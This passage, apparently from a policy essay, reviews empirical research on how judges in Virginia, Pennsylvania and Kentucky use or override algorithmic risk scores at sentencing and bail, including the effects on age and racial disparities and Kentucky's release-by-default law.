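Poor prediction is one possible explanation for the disappointing reoffending figures. The score accounted for less than 2% of the variation in who reoffended, although it did distinguish higher-risk from lower-risk defendants. Among those who stayed out of jail and prison, the highest-scoring tenth reoffended about 14 percentage points more often than the lowest-scoring tenth. A machine learning model that Stevenson and Doleac built for comparison did no better. They also considered whether prison was making people more likely to offend later, and found no sign of it.

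Their preferred explanation is that judges had goals other than the one the tool was designed to serve. A 21-year-old with a clean record gets more points for age than a 50-year-old gets for having been in prison five times. The scoring is sound as a prediction, because young people do reoffend more. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, because they see young people as impulsive, easily led and therefore less to blame.

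The two aims can conflict. Suppose a judge scores each defendant from 0 to 100 for risk and for blame, and imprisons anyone whose scores total more than 80. A 21-year-old man with 40 for risk and 30 for blame totals 70 and avoids prison. A 45-year-old man with 25 for risk and 60 for blame totals 85 and goes to prison. The judge assessed both risks correctly, and a better risk score would not have changed either decision. But a researcher who looks only at reoffending will conclude that the judge imprisoned the safer man by mistake.

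An override is an error of prediction only if the judge would have decided differently on learning the true risk. Stevenson and Doleac could not ask each judge this, but they could see which defendants benefited from overrides. Among defendants with the same score and the same recommended sentence, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert those under 23. This held for defendants with and without a tick, and the difference is large for those without one, since judges diverted only 16% of them overall. The researchers' own measure of risk did not help predict which defendants judges would divert. If judges had been correcting the tool's mistakes about risk, they would probably have favored defendants whom this second measure rated as safer.

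The data record sentences but not motives. Some judges may have mistakenly believed that young defendants were less dangerous than their scores implied, so part of the leniency could be error. But deliberate mercy fits better with the rest of the law. Every state has separate courts for juveniles, and a number of states have special provisions for offenders in their late teens or early twenties.

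Some theories of punishment would even require such overrides. Garrett and Monahan describe Norval Morris's "limiting retributivism", in which blame sets the upper limit of a sentence and the judge may consider risk only below that limit. If a young man's reduced blame justifies at most six months, a high risk score can't justify a year. A low score can still justify a sentence below the limit, which is how Virginia's legislature meant judges to use the tool.

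If judges are unwilling to act on one of the best predictors of crime, any risk tool will achieve less at sentencing than a calculation based on reoffending alone would suggest. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, Stevenson and Slobogin worry about scores with secret formulas. A judge who sees only "high risk", and doesn't know that the label comes mostly from age, might lengthen a sentence because of the defendant's youth, which would otherwise have shortened it. Virginia's judges can avoid this mistake by checking the page that lists the points.

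The discretion that let judges be lenient with young defendants also left room for racial disparities. Among defendants without a tick, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to divert black defendants than white defendants with the same score and recommended sentence. The gap grew to 4.5 points after Stevenson and Doleac adjusted for age, sex, employment and their own measure of risk. Other facts about the cases might explain some of the gap, but no accepted principle of sentencing treats race as a reason for a harsher sentence.

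### Simulating full compliance

Stevenson and Doleac estimated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool, which is the closest thing to evidence about a binding version. In their simulation, everyone below the cut-off avoids jail and prison. Everyone above it receives the sentence that a statistical model predicts from the risk score and the sentence the guidelines recommend. They fitted the model to sentences that judges imposed in the tool's first two years. The model uses no other information about a defendant, so the simulated sentences include no special leniency for young defendants or anyone else. Defendants without a score keep their actual sentences.

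The table sets the tool's actual effect on each gap beside its simulated effect. An asterisk marks estimates that are not statistically significant.

| | Actual change | Change with full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Incarceration of under-23s relative to older defendants | +4.2 points | +15.6 points |
| Sentence length of under-23s relative to older defendants | +12% | +45% |
| Incarceration of black relative to white defendants | −1.4 points* | +3.8 points |
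| Sentence length of black relative to white defendants | +3%* | +9%* |

The tool made sentences harsher for young defendants relative to older ones, and full compliance would have widened that gap nearly four times as much. The simulated effect on the racial gap is smaller, which Stevenson and Doleac attribute to how judges sentenced before the tool arrived. Young defendants and black defendants both have high risk scores, but judges had been lenient with young defendants and were already sentencing black defendants more harshly. Following the tool would have ended that leniency but added less to the existing racial gap.

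In the main simulation, all low-risk defendants go home, but Virginia's rules also allow a judge to divert someone from prison to a short jail term. When Stevenson and Doleac instead gave low-risk defendants facing prison 6 or 12 months in jail, the age gap remained large but the racial gap shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Any racial difference in the scores matters more when the sentences for low and high scores are further apart.

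The simulation's treatment of people above the cut-off is more debatable, because Virginia's tool makes no recommendation about them and "complying" with it could mean several things. The simulation gives the same sentence to everyone with the same score and recommended range, which removes the leniency that judges had been showing to young people above the cut-off. A legislature could instead make diversion compulsory below the cut-off and leave judges free above it. Young defendants would then lose much less, because judges could continue to be lenient with them.

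The choice matters for incarceration too, as Garrett and Monahan's figures for defendants with a score in the 2016 fiscal year make clear.

| | Low risk | Higher risk | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverted | 1,433 | 941 | 2,374 |
| Not diverted | 1,963 | 3,079 | 5,042 |

Judges diverted 32% of these defendants. If diversion had been compulsory for everyone at low risk and nothing else had changed, the share would have been 58%. If the law had also forbidden diversion for everyone else, it would have been 46%, and 941 people would have lost a lighter sentence that a judge thought they should have. Stevenson and Doleac likewise conclude in their 2024 article that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration, though it would have lengthened sentences for the young. The number of people behind bars would have fallen by less than the number diverted rose, because nearly half of the low-risk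 people who received diversion in 2016 went to jail instead of prison.

Stevenson and Doleac did not simulate reoffending because the selective labels problem made it too speculative. Defendants who narrowly missed a diversion recommendation, and so spent more time locked up, were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years. This suggests that compulsory diversion would have led to some additional crime by people near the cut-off. Judges would also have locked up more young people, which would have prevented some crime, but nobody has estimated the net effect.

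Any such simulation also assumes that everyone else behaves as before. Prosecutors fill in many of the worksheets and decide what to charge. They had little reason to manipulate the worksheets or the charges when the score was advisory, but a binding score would give a prosecutor who wanted a prison term a reason to choose a charge that made the defendant ineligible.

To approximate a stronger rule, Stevenson and Doleac also looked at courts where the tool already had more influence, picking out the judges whose sentences jumped most at the cut-off. Reoffending did not fall in these judges' courts either, but sentences for black defendants rose by about 17% relative to those for white defendants. Statewide, the racial gap showed no clear change. The researchers treat the wider gap as only a warning sign, because judges who respond strongly to a risk score may differ from their colleagues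 in other ways.

### What Virginia's judges think of the tool

Between November 2017 and January 2018, Garrett and Monahan sent an anonymous survey to all 161 of Virginia's circuit judges, who hear its felony cases, and 85 replied. Eight in ten thought that the sentence for a drug or property crime should depend partly on the risk of reoffending, so outright hostility to prediction can't explain why judges declined most of the recommendations. Only about half said that they always or almost always considered the tool's result, and about a third relied mainly on their own experience.

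Many judges had a practical reason for declining the recommendation. About three-quarters said that alternatives to incarceration in their area, such as drug treatment, were inadequate or almost nonexistent, and a similar share said that having more would change how they sentenced. One described a 13-week wait for a first mental health interview. These are judges' own accounts, from the half who replied, but Garrett and Monahan also found that judges imposed more non-jail sentences in places with more treatment services. A stronger recommendation would not solve the problem in places that have no alternatives to jail.

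Judges varied widely in how often they diverted low-risk defendants from prison. In 2016 one judge diverted 7% of them and another diverted 85%. Some of this variation must be due to chance, since a judge with few eligible cases can easily have an extreme rate. But averages for whole judicial circuits, which cover more cases, still ran from 22% to 67%, so a low-risk defendant's chance of avoiding prison depended heavily on where the case was heard. Training did little to make judges more consistent, as new judges saw a 26-slide presentation with only two slides about the tool.

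Garrett and Monahan also asked about a stronger rule, under which a judge who declined to divert a low-risk defendant would have to give a written reason. This would make the recommendation a presumptive default. Six in ten judges thought the rule would increase diversion, but two-thirds opposed it, several because of the extra paperwork. The objection to paperwork is some evidence that the rule would have an effect, since even a few minutes of writing per case makes refusing more work. The size of the effect is harder to estimate. In Kentucky's bail courts, where a few spoken words were enough to depart from the default, the median judge still set it aside about two-thirds of the time.

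## Pennsylvania: a sentencing tool created by law that judges disregard

Pennsylvania's legislature, like Virginia's, ordered the creation of a risk tool for sentencing, and courts have had it since July 2020. But only two of the 15 judges who discussed it with a researcher looked at it regularly. Another didn't believe that the county had such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview.

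### How criticism changed the tool

In 2010 the legislature told the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing, which writes the state's sentencing guidelines, to adopt a risk assessment instrument. Lawmakers wanted to curb a growing prison population by finding defendants whom judges could safely punish without prison, according to the Associated Press article *New risk-analysis approved for use by Pennsylvania judges* (2019).

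The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing studied 131,055 people sentenced between 2004 and 2006 and built a risk scale from 0 to 18. Its *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019) lists the factors as age, sex, juvenile record, and the number and type of past and current convictions. A score below 5 means low risk and 12 or more means high risk. Pruss (2023) notes in *Ghosting the Machine* that being under 21 adds 5 points. Nobody under 21 can therefore count as low risk, even with a clean record, although the tool is meant to find candidates for lighter punishment.

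The Commission published five proposals between 2015 and 2019. From 2017 on, it received more than 100 public submissions, most of them hostile. Critics argued that criminal records reflect racial bias in policing and that the tool could put more people in prison. The AI Now Institute (2019), a research group that studies the social effects of AI, and a center at New York University's law school sent joint comments in June and November 2018 and responded again to the revised version. County probation officers objected to the extra work. Seven Democrats sponsored a bill to repeal the mandate, but it died in committee (LegiScan, *PA SB474*, 2019).

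The Commission had to produce a tool, so it removed the most disputed parts.

| | Earlier design | Final design | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome predicted | Rearrest | Reconviction | Arrests partly reflect racial profiling |
| Separate scale for crimes against a person | Included | Dropped | Under 5% committed one, so false alarms were common |
| Cut-off for high risk | 10 | 12 | Fewer people wrongly labeled high risk |
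| What the judge sees | Score, risk factors and reoffending rates | "Additional Information" or "NA" | Risk labels could prejudice the judge |

Graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University who reviewed the tool in 2019 wanted the Commission to drop the high-risk category. They found that 48% of the people whom the tool classed as high risk did not reoffend. The Commission replied that the tool had classed 77% of those who did reoffend as high risk. Both figures come from a table that divides the sample roughly in half, with 22,914 people counted as high risk and 22,938 as low risk. They are a poor guide to the final tool, which puts only about 4% of defendants in the high-risk category.

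The idea of hiding the score came from the state bar association, which had voted unanimously to recommend rejecting the tool. It argued that if the goal was to give judges fuller reports, probation offices could prepare them without any judge seeing a risk score. The Commission adopted a version of this idea and approved the tool by 7 votes to 2 in September 2019. The guideline form judges receive at sentencing now shows "Additional Information" if the defendant is low or high risk, and "NA" if the risk is typical. The additional information is usually a presentence report, which describes the offense and the defendant's background.

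### What the law requires of the judge

The legislature's own wording is weak. The statute says that the Commission "shall adopt" an instrument "for the sentencing court to use", but that the instrument "may be used as an aide". Counsel Stack's *Adoption of risk assessment instrument* shows that the statute was still in force in 2026. By contrast, the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Adoption of guidelines for sentencing* says that courts "shall" consider the sentencing guidelines.

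The Commission's firmer rule, in the Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument standards*, is that from July 1, 2020 "the court shall use" the software to identify cases in which it recommends additional information. The tool covers defendants who went to trial or pleaded guilty without a negotiated sentence, except in drunk-driving cases.

Pennsylvania formally requires judges to consider the tool's result, but that result is only a suggestion to seek more information and doesn't recommend a sentence. The judge may decline to order a report, or order one and ignore it. Because the software prints the notation automatically, a court could arguably "use" the tool without the judge reading the result.

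### What the judges said

Pruss invited 86 judges to take part and interviewed the 15 who agreed, from Philadelphia, Allegheny, Delaware, Dauphin and York counties. She also spoke to three probation officers and four current or former Commission staff. Two people from an organization that campaigns against life sentences without parole, one of them formerly incarcerated, helped her write the questions. Pruss discloses that she has campaigned against the use of such technology.

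Even the two judges who regularly checked the notation could not remember it ever leading them to order a report. Five judges called the tool "useless" or "worthless". Several asked Pruss to show them where on the form it appeared. All but two had some mistaken belief about it, for example that it shows a risk score or that the judge has to activate it.

Distrust of algorithms alone does not explain why the judges disregarded the tool. About half worried that a formula would ignore the defendant's humanity, and some worried about racial bias. But a small majority favored using risk tools at some stage of a criminal case, and many wanted more data at sentencing. Some wanted to see the calculation or a plain label of high, moderate or low. Four were openly enthusiastic about risk assessment, but only one of them regularly consulted this tool.

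Pruss attributes the neglect mainly to the way courts and the Commission work:

- Judges already had settled habits about presentence reports, which varied by county. Some ordered a report after every trial, some only in serious cases and some almost never. Nearly half found the reports unhelpful, often because they could learn the same things by talking to the defendant.
- The Commission had removed the scores in response to its critics, which left judges with little to use.
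- Judges learned little about the tool. The Commission had planned six months of training for the first half of 2020, and the pandemic disrupted it. One judge told Pruss that they were attending an online training session in the background during the interview.

The fifteen judges who volunteered to discuss the risk tool can't represent every judge in the state, and they probably know more about it than most. That bias strengthens the finding that judges disregard the tool, since the judges who declined would be even less likely to use it. The Commission's own early analysis also found no change in how often judges ordered reports after the tool was introduced.

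That analysis doesn't completely rule out an effect on sentences. A judge could read "Additional Information" as a warning and impose a harsher sentence without ordering any, and one judge told Pruss that the phrase might raise concerns about the defendant's dangerousness. That reading would usually be wrong, because roughly four in five flagged defendants are low risk. The Commission estimates that about 18% of all defendants are low risk and 4% are high risk.

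### Why a legal duty can have no effect

The tool changes a sentence in the way the Commission intended only if the judge notices the notation, orders a report because of it, learns something new from the report, and then chooses a different sentence. If each step happened half the time, the tool would change about 6 in 100 of the flagged sentences. According to the judges Pruss interviewed, most of the steps rarely happened.

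Following the tool could also keep defendants in jail longer and create more work for probation departments. A presentence report can take 60 days or longer, so a low-risk defendant who was in jail and facing a short sentence could spend more time locked up because the tool had flagged the case. One judge refused to keep people in jail for another eight weeks on a computer's advice. The Commission expected the tool to flag about 9,750 cases a year but gave probation departments no extra money to write the reports. A probation officer who had feared a flood of requests was relieved that it never came.

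Ignoring the notation had no consequences for a judge. Pruss saw no sign that anyone was using the tool to monitor individual judges. The Commission's July 2019 draft required judges to record whether the court had received and considered a report whenever the tool recommended one, but a judge who had never ordered a report could truthfully answer no. Even if judges had been required to sign that they had read the notation, they would have learned almost nothing from it.

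Pruss cites the case in arguing that risk tools should be abolished because they use up scarce resources and have shown little benefit. The case shows that a decade of work can produce nothing that judges use, but it is weaker evidence about risk tools in general because the final version never gave judges a prediction. Some opponents were glad of this, and a community organizer in Philadelphia called the weakened tool "considerably less damaging" than the earlier one.

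### Judges who use scores when it suits them

Judges who see scores don't necessarily use them as a guide. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 of the 61 judges who handled bail hearings in four large urban courts and watched about 50 hours of hearings in one of the courts. The judges cited scores selectively, when a score helped them with a problem they already had.

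One such problem was time, since hearings most often lasted about five minutes and a judge who had not read the file could at least look at the score. One judge found scores most useful when they were very high or very low. Others disregarded a score when it conflicted with their view of the charge. A judge whom Esthappan calls Garcia dismissed the high score of a 62-year-old accused of possessing 0.1 grams of crack, because it rested on a long criminal record. In a hearing Esthappan watched, Garcia detained a man with a low score because police had charged him with using a high-capacity gun magazine.

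Scores also protected judges from criticism. Judges in one county said they did not want to read about their decisions in the next day's newspaper. If a released defendant with a high score commits a serious crime, the public may ask why the judge ignored the score, but nobody asks why a judge kept a low-risk defendant in jail. An advisory score can therefore influence a judge more when it is high than when it is low.

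Esthappan concludes that judges used scores to justify punitive decisions, but some of the examples show the opposite. A judge called Hall admitted to citing a low score to explain a release that the victim opposed, much as Virginia's judges may have used low scores as cover for lenient sentences in rape cases. Esthappan acknowledges that the interviews do not systematically show how these habits affect who goes free.

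A judge's reference to the score, whether heard in court or read in a transcript, doesn't show whether the score influenced the decision. The judge may have decided first and then cited the score for support, in which case it changed nothing. But if the judge would not have dared to release the defendant without a score to cite, the score did influence the decision.

### Officers who change the recommendation first

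The score a judge sees may already reflect someone else's discretion. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work, 48 of them in Virginia. Many were pretrial officers, who interview defendants in jail, calculate the score and write a report for the bail hearing. Some factors in Virginia's bail tool, which is separate from its sentencing tool, call for judgment.

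Officers in the same agency defined employment differently. One counted a defendant as employed at 20 hours of work a week, including informal work, while a colleague required 30 hours and excluded odd jobs. Another officer admitted to going back and changing the answers on employment and drug use in borderline cases to see whether the recommendation would change, and sometimes keeping the new answers.

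Virginia also lets officers override the recommendation openly if they give the court written reasons. Under state guidelines, they should do so in no more than 15% of cases. Officers can get around this limit by leaving the recommendation in place and describing "aggravating" circumstances to the judge. Some officers overrode release recommendations because they thought people addicted to drugs were safer in jail, and others because they feared blame. One officer opposed release in rape cases whatever the tool recommended, preferring to leave responsibility for any release to the judge.

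Riley distinguishes overrides by whether a rule provides for them, whether they leave a record, who can see them and whether they break a rule. An officer's formal override leaves a written explanation, but a changed answer about employment may leave no recognizable trace.

When officers change answers, a study that compares judges' decisions with recorded recommendations can overstate how often defendants get the outcome the tool would have recommended. Suppose the tool would recommend release for 100 defendants, but officers change the answers for 10 of them so that it recommends detention. If the judge follows every recommendation, the agreement rate is 100%, even though those 10 defendants would otherwise have been recommended for release. Riley's interviews show that some officers do this, but not how often.

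Kentucky has removed much of this discretion by calculating PSA scores in state-run call centers, without interviewing defendants. Officers there still write reports on defendants' finances, conduct and drug use, which can lead a judge to depart from the recommendation.

### How far to trust judges' accounts

Interviews are good evidence of what judges know and how they understand their duties. When a judge asks where on the form a recommendation appears, we can be fairly sure the judge has not been relying on it. Interviews also reveal practices that court data would miss, such as changing a defendant's answers. But they don't reliably show how much a score influences decisions, because judges may not know this themselves.

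In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) gave invented bail cases to eight judges who already used the PSA in their own courts, and asked them to think aloud as they decided. One judge claimed never to look at the recommendations in court. Two others said they relied mainly on the facts of the case, but then described deferring to the PSA when a score was extreme or when its recommendation was close to their own view. Yacoby and colleagues point out that people often misdescribe their own reasoning, and that judges have a motive to play down a tool that might threaten their independence.

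Judges can also overstate their agreement with a tool. In a national survey by DeMichele and colleagues that Esthappan cites, 79% of judges said they always or often made decisions consistent with the tool's recommendations. Even if that is accurate, they might have made many of the same decisions without the tool.

The think-aloud study mainly tested whether explanations would help. To show how sensitive the tool was to small changes, the researchers told the judge after each decision how the recommendation would have changed if one fact about the defendant had been different, such as one fewer missed hearing. At first the judges thought the changes were real and started to revise their decisions. Once they understood that the changes were hypothetical, they almost entirely ignored them, because their job was to judge the person in front of them. Four of the eight judges had received extra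 training on the explanations, but it made no difference to their decisions. The Pennsylvania judges who asked for more detail might have found some kinds of detail no more useful than the notation they had.

### The rule on paper and the rule that judges feel

One of the eight judges, P3, said that the trainers had asked judges to follow the PSA's recommendations because the program was a pilot and they wanted to assess how well it worked. P3 reported often deferring to recommendations even when they seemed too burdensome for the defendant. A researcher who had attended the training instead remembered the trainers telling judges that the final decision was theirs, but that nobody could evaluate the tool if they never followed it. By this account, P3 had interpreted a remark about evaluating the tool as close to an order to follow it.

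The law left P3 completely free, but P3 felt an obligation to defer. Under Pennsylvania's rule, courts "shall use" a tool, yet most of the judges Pruss interviewed felt no obligation to do so. Whatever a rule's text requires, how bound judges feel by it depends on what they hear in training, who reviews their work, whether anyone will blame them for a mistake, and whether they have heard of the rule. Someone who compared the courts only by their statutes could wrongly predict more influence in Pennsylvania than in P3's court, because Pennsylvania's statute imposes the stronger duty.

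How binding judges believe advice to be may also affect experiments. The Wisconsin and Utah trials measured how judges responded to advice they were free to ignore, but the judges knew that researchers were evaluating the tool. If some of them felt a duty to the evaluation, as P3 did, the trials would have measured the combined influence of that duty and the advice, and the sense of duty could fade once the researchers left.

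## Kentucky: from optional scores to a default of release

Pennsylvania required courts to use a tool that gave judges neither a score nor a recommended sentence. In Kentucky, bail judges could already ask for a defendant's risk level before June 8, 2011, when a new law required them to consider it and made release the default. The formula for calculating risk stayed the same, so researchers can use the new law to study how a prediction's legal force affects judges' decisions.

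### What House Bill 463 changed

The legislature wanted to slow the growth of the state's jails and prisons. Kentucky's inmate population grew by 45% between 2000 and 2010, compared with 13% nationally, according to *Safe, Fair and Effective Pretrial Justice is Crucial to Law Enforcement*, an article from the International Association of Chiefs of Police. The resulting law, House Bill 463, was about 150 pages long. According to the summary in the Kentucky General Assembly's *House Bill 463*, the law also let police issue citations instead of making arrests for some misdemeanors, capped bail for certain crimes, and gave defendants credit toward bail for time spent in jail. Any of these provisions could have changed who came before a judge or what bail the judge set.

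For the bail call itself, the law made two changes.

| | Before June 8, 2011 | From June 8, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Discussing the risk level | Optional | Required |
| Low or moderate risk | No recommendation | No money bail, unless the judge gives a reason |
| High risk | No recommendation | No recommendation |

The levels came from the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment, 12 yes-or-no questions that a pretrial officer answered after interviewing the defendant. A pending case added 7 points, a past conviction for felony escape added 3, and each of the other ten factors added 1 or 2. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The officer told the judge the level but not the points.

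The 21-year-old shoplifter from the first section would get 7 points for his pending case, 2 for his misdemeanor conviction and 2 for his missed hearing. These 11 points would put him at moderate risk, so the default would be release without money bail. He would get 2 more points if he had no verified local address going back a year, and another 1 if he also had no verified job or other support. That would take him to 14, and the default would no longer apply. His age would not affect his score, although it counts heavily in the PSA.

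The law's wording is stronger than its effect. Under the Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Pretrial release and bail options*, the court "shall order" release without money bail if a defendant "poses low risk of flight", is likely to appear and is not likely to endanger others. But this condition refers to the defendant's risk, not to the score, so a judge who thinks that a "low risk" defendant will flee can find that the condition is not met and that release is not required. This may be why a phrase such as "flight risk" was enough to depart from the default. By 2016 the statutes also required the court to consider the risk assessment itself, and in 2024 a bill in the Kentucky General Assembly proposed deleting that requirement.

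The legislature made it harder for judges to refuse release to some drug defendants. If a drug charge would normally lead to probation, the Kentucky Revised Statutes (2011) entitle the defendant to release without money bail. A judge who finds the defendant dangerous or likely to flee can refuse release, but must explain why in a written order. This default depends on the charge, not on a risk score. The legislature did not go so far as to require written reasons for departing from the risk levels.

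Garrett and Monahan write that states have made risk tools advisory rather than presumptive or mandatory, while Stevenson and Doleac (2018) call Kentucky's rule a presumptive default. The choice of label matters little in practice when a judge can depart from the default in two words.

The default was also far more lenient than the judges. Albright found that 90% of cases fell in the low and moderate groups, but before the law judges had forgone money bail in only 32% of cases. Full compliance would have nearly tripled the share of defendants without money bail. To match judges' existing practice, the legislature would have had to recommend release only for scores below 4, instead of below 14.

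### More people without money bail, few more out of jail

In data on more than a million criminal cases, Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that the law had a large effect on the type of bail but a small effect on who went home. The two effects could differ because some defendants pay their bail.

In the months after the change, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020), which interviewed Stevenson about the study. The rise was larger among low- and moderate-risk defendants. But Stevenson and Doleac report that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who got out of jail before trial, with or without paying, rose only from 63% to 67%. If judges had always followed the default, it would have risen by 37 points, to 100%, which is about nine times the actual rise.

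No court would quite reach the 37-point maximum, because that would require everyone without money bail to be released, which did not happen in Dane County. But even against a maximum of 30 points, a 4-point rise would not look large.

Most of the difference between the two results probably comes from defendants who would have paid. Suppose judges stop requiring money from 13 defendants in every 100. If 9 of them would have found the money anyway, only 4 more people go home. The other 9 still benefit because they keep their money. Kentucky bans commercial bondsmen, who might otherwise have put it up for a fee. A review procedure may also have reduced the effect on release. Albright explains that when a defendant has not paid within 24 hours, the pretrial officer tells the court and the judge can change the bail. Some defendants would therefore have gone home a day or so later even if judges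 had first given them money bail.

Stevenson and Doleac report that within a couple of years the release rate had fallen below its level before the reform. The rise in release without bail payments faded more slowly, but more than half of it had disappeared by the start of 2016. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges "were going back to their prior ways". Virginia's judges seem to have done much the same.

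A return to old habits can't fully explain the decline, because it would only have brought the release rate back to its starting level, and the rate fell below that. Something else must also have pushed it down, and without the law it might have fallen further. Kentucky also replaced its own tool with the PSA in July 2013, so judges were responding to scores from a different formula during the later part of the decline.

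Stevenson also found that missed hearings and crime before trial increased. Some increase is almost unavoidable when more people are out of jail, but supporters of risk tools had promised more release without harming public safety. Some of the additional missed hearings may have come from people who would have been out of jail under either system. Defendants who have paid bail lose the money if they miss a hearing, and the law removed that incentive to appear for many people.

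### How often judges set the default aside

The median judge in Kentucky granted release without money bail to only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants. Some judges granted it to more than 70% of them, and others almost never did. Two people with the same risk level and the same statutory default could have very different chances of avoiding money bail, depending on which judge took the officer's call.

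These agreement rates don't measure how much the law influenced judges. A judge who released 70% of these defendants without money bail may have done the same before 2011, in which case the law didn't change that judge's decisions. A judge who went from 10% to 30% would have responded strongly to the law while still overriding the default in most cases.

Stevenson and Doleac think elections help explain the overrides. Kentucky's judges must win elections, and voters are more likely to punish a mistaken release than a needless detention. Governors appoint New Jersey's judges, and two governors in a row supported bail reform there. After New Jersey adopted a risk tool as part of its bail reform, its jail population fell sharply. The comparison is suggestive, but New Jersey changed its bail law much more broadly than Kentucky did, so the way it selects judges may have had little to do with the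 drop.

### Racial disparities

Stevenson found that the law had no effect on racial disparities in pretrial detention once she accounted for regional trends. The adjustment matters because Black and white defendants are not spread evenly across the state. Suppose release rates rise by 8 percentage points for everyone in a rural county where nearly all defendants are white, and by 2 points for everyone in a city where half are Black. The statewide racial gap widens, even though judges in each place responded to the law in the same way for both races.

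Adjusting for region removes this kind of change, so the result suggests that the tool did not change the gap in how courts in the same area treated Black and white defendants. The gap could still have widened across the state, because a law that rural judges follow and city judges ignore can leave Black defendants worse off relative to white ones.

Some weaker evidence suggests that judges treated the same recommendation differently by race. Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* describes a 2019 study in which judges were more likely to disregard release recommendations for moderate-risk Black defendants than for moderate-risk white defendants. The article credits the study to Stevenson, possibly by mistake, and gives no figures. This finding and Stevenson's could both be true, because an override leads to detention only when the defendant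 can't pay bail.

Albright's research does not settle the matter. A 2023 draft included a result about race, but the full paper of April 2025 does not, and it uses race only as a control variable. Judges in her study period could have learned a defendant's race from court forms or, sometimes, inferred it from the defendant's name. Officials have since removed race and ethnicity from the forms.

### Separating the recommendation from the risk level

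While Stevenson measured the effect of the whole law, Albright tried to measure how much of the change came from the recommendation alone. She studied about 131,000 first bail decisions between March 18, 2011 and June 30, 2013, although one of her results tables lists about 142,000. Her data start in March 2011 because the formula changed slightly that month, so they cover less than three months before the law.

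She left out offenses for which the law required police to issue citations, since people accused of them might no longer have been jailed after June. The court data contained only risk levels, so she reconstructed each defendant's points from the 12 factors. This let her compare defendants with 13 and 14 points, whom the judge would have seen only as "moderate" and "high" risk.

Her simpler comparison uses high-risk defendants as a control group, because the law gave judges no recommendation about them. If judges had become more lenient overall in June 2011, the share of defendants without money bail should have risen in every risk group, but it rose only in the groups where the default applied.

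| Defendants | No money bail before the law | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| All low and moderate risk | 31% | +16 points |
| Score of 0 | 60% | +15 points |
| Score of 13 | 18% | +10 points |

The overall effect has a margin of error of about 4 points. It is an increase of about half over the starting rate.

The high-risk group also provides some evidence on mandatory consideration, because considering the risk level was the only new duty judges had in these cases. The share of defendants without money bail was nearly the same before and after the duty took effect, so the requirement made little visible difference. This evidence is weak, though, because most judges were probably hearing the risk levels already and few high-risk defendants avoided money bail.

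This comparison can't fully separate the effect of the recommendation from the effects of the law's other provisions. For example, the cap on bail for certain crimes may have made money bail less worthwhile for minor charges, which are probably more common among defendants with low scores. Albright's second comparison is less affected by this problem because it includes only defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

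After the law, defendants just below the boundary were 12.7 points more likely to avoid money bail than defendants just above it. Part of this gap came from two differences other than the recommendation. The judge heard "moderate" for defendants below the boundary and "high" for those above it, and those just above it were more likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves an effect of 6.2 points for the recommendation.

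The subtraction works only if judges were already hearing the risk levels when this was optional. If many weren't hearing them, part of the 6.2 points would come from judges newly hearing "moderate" or "high". Nobody recorded what officers and judges said on the calls, so Albright relied on the boundary between low and moderate risk to estimate how often they used the levels. At that boundary the label changes but the recommendation does not, because the default covers both groups.

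| Boundary | Gap before the law | Gap after the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate and high (13 and 14 points) | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
| Low and moderate (5 and 6 points) | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

After the law required judges to hear the level in every case, the effect of a "low" label compared with "moderate" was 9.9 points. Before the law, it was 7.9 points. This is 80% of 9.9, as we would expect if judges had been using the levels in 80% of cases and responding to them as they did after the law.

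The remaining 20% of cases allow a correction. If L is the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high", the effect of the recommendation alone is

R = 6.2 − 0.20 × L

Albright can't observe the label's effect, L, directly, but she can estimate its range. The 6.5-percentage-point gap before the law included the effect of the label in 80% of cases, so L can be at most 6.5 ÷ 0.80, or about 8.1 percentage points. It is at least zero if a "high" label never makes judges more lenient. The recommendation's effect, R, therefore lies between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. Judges set no money bail for only 16% of defendants with a risk score of 14, so the recommendation raised leniency by roughly 30 to 40% for people near the boundary.

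The lower limit of that range depends heavily on the 80%, which Albright inferred from less than three months of earlier data. If judges had been using the levels in only 60% of cases, the lower limit would be about 2 points by the same calculation, and at 50% it would be about zero.

In her other check, which does not rely on this estimate, Albright looked at people facing misdemeanor charges who had no risk factors, about 7% of cases. A new "low risk" label adds almost nothing to what a judge can already see about these people. Yet the share of them without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. The label could hardly have contributed to this rise, though the cap on bail could have.

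The two checks have different weaknesses, but both point to an effect of the recommendation itself. Together with the results for the high-risk group, they suggest that making release the default changed more decisions than making judges hear the score. However, Albright's data cover only the first two years, ending in June 2013, before most of the decline in release without bail payments that Stevenson describes.

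### Why a recommendation can matter when the prediction stays the same

Albright proposes that Kentucky's recommendation changed how much blame judges expected for a mistake. If it had only informed them about risk, it should have had no effect on judges who already knew the risk level.

In her model, a judge wants to avoid criticism. The judge is worse off after setting money bail if the defendant stays in jail, and after not setting it if the defendant misses court or gets arrested. If a defendant pays money bail and then commits a crime, the judge isn't blamed, because the crime seems to justify the harsher decision.

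Suppose a defendant would have a 50% chance of staying in jail with money bail, and the judge puts the cost of detention at 1. The defendant has an 18% chance of misconduct after release without money bail, and the judge would suffer a cost of 4 from the resulting criticism. The expected costs to the judge are

money bail: 0.50 × 1 = 0.50

no money bail: 0.18 × 4 = 0.72

The judge sets money bail. Now the legislature recommends release for this risk level. If the defendant commits a crime, the judge can point to the law, and the criticism falls by half:

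no money bail: 0.18 × 2 = 0.36

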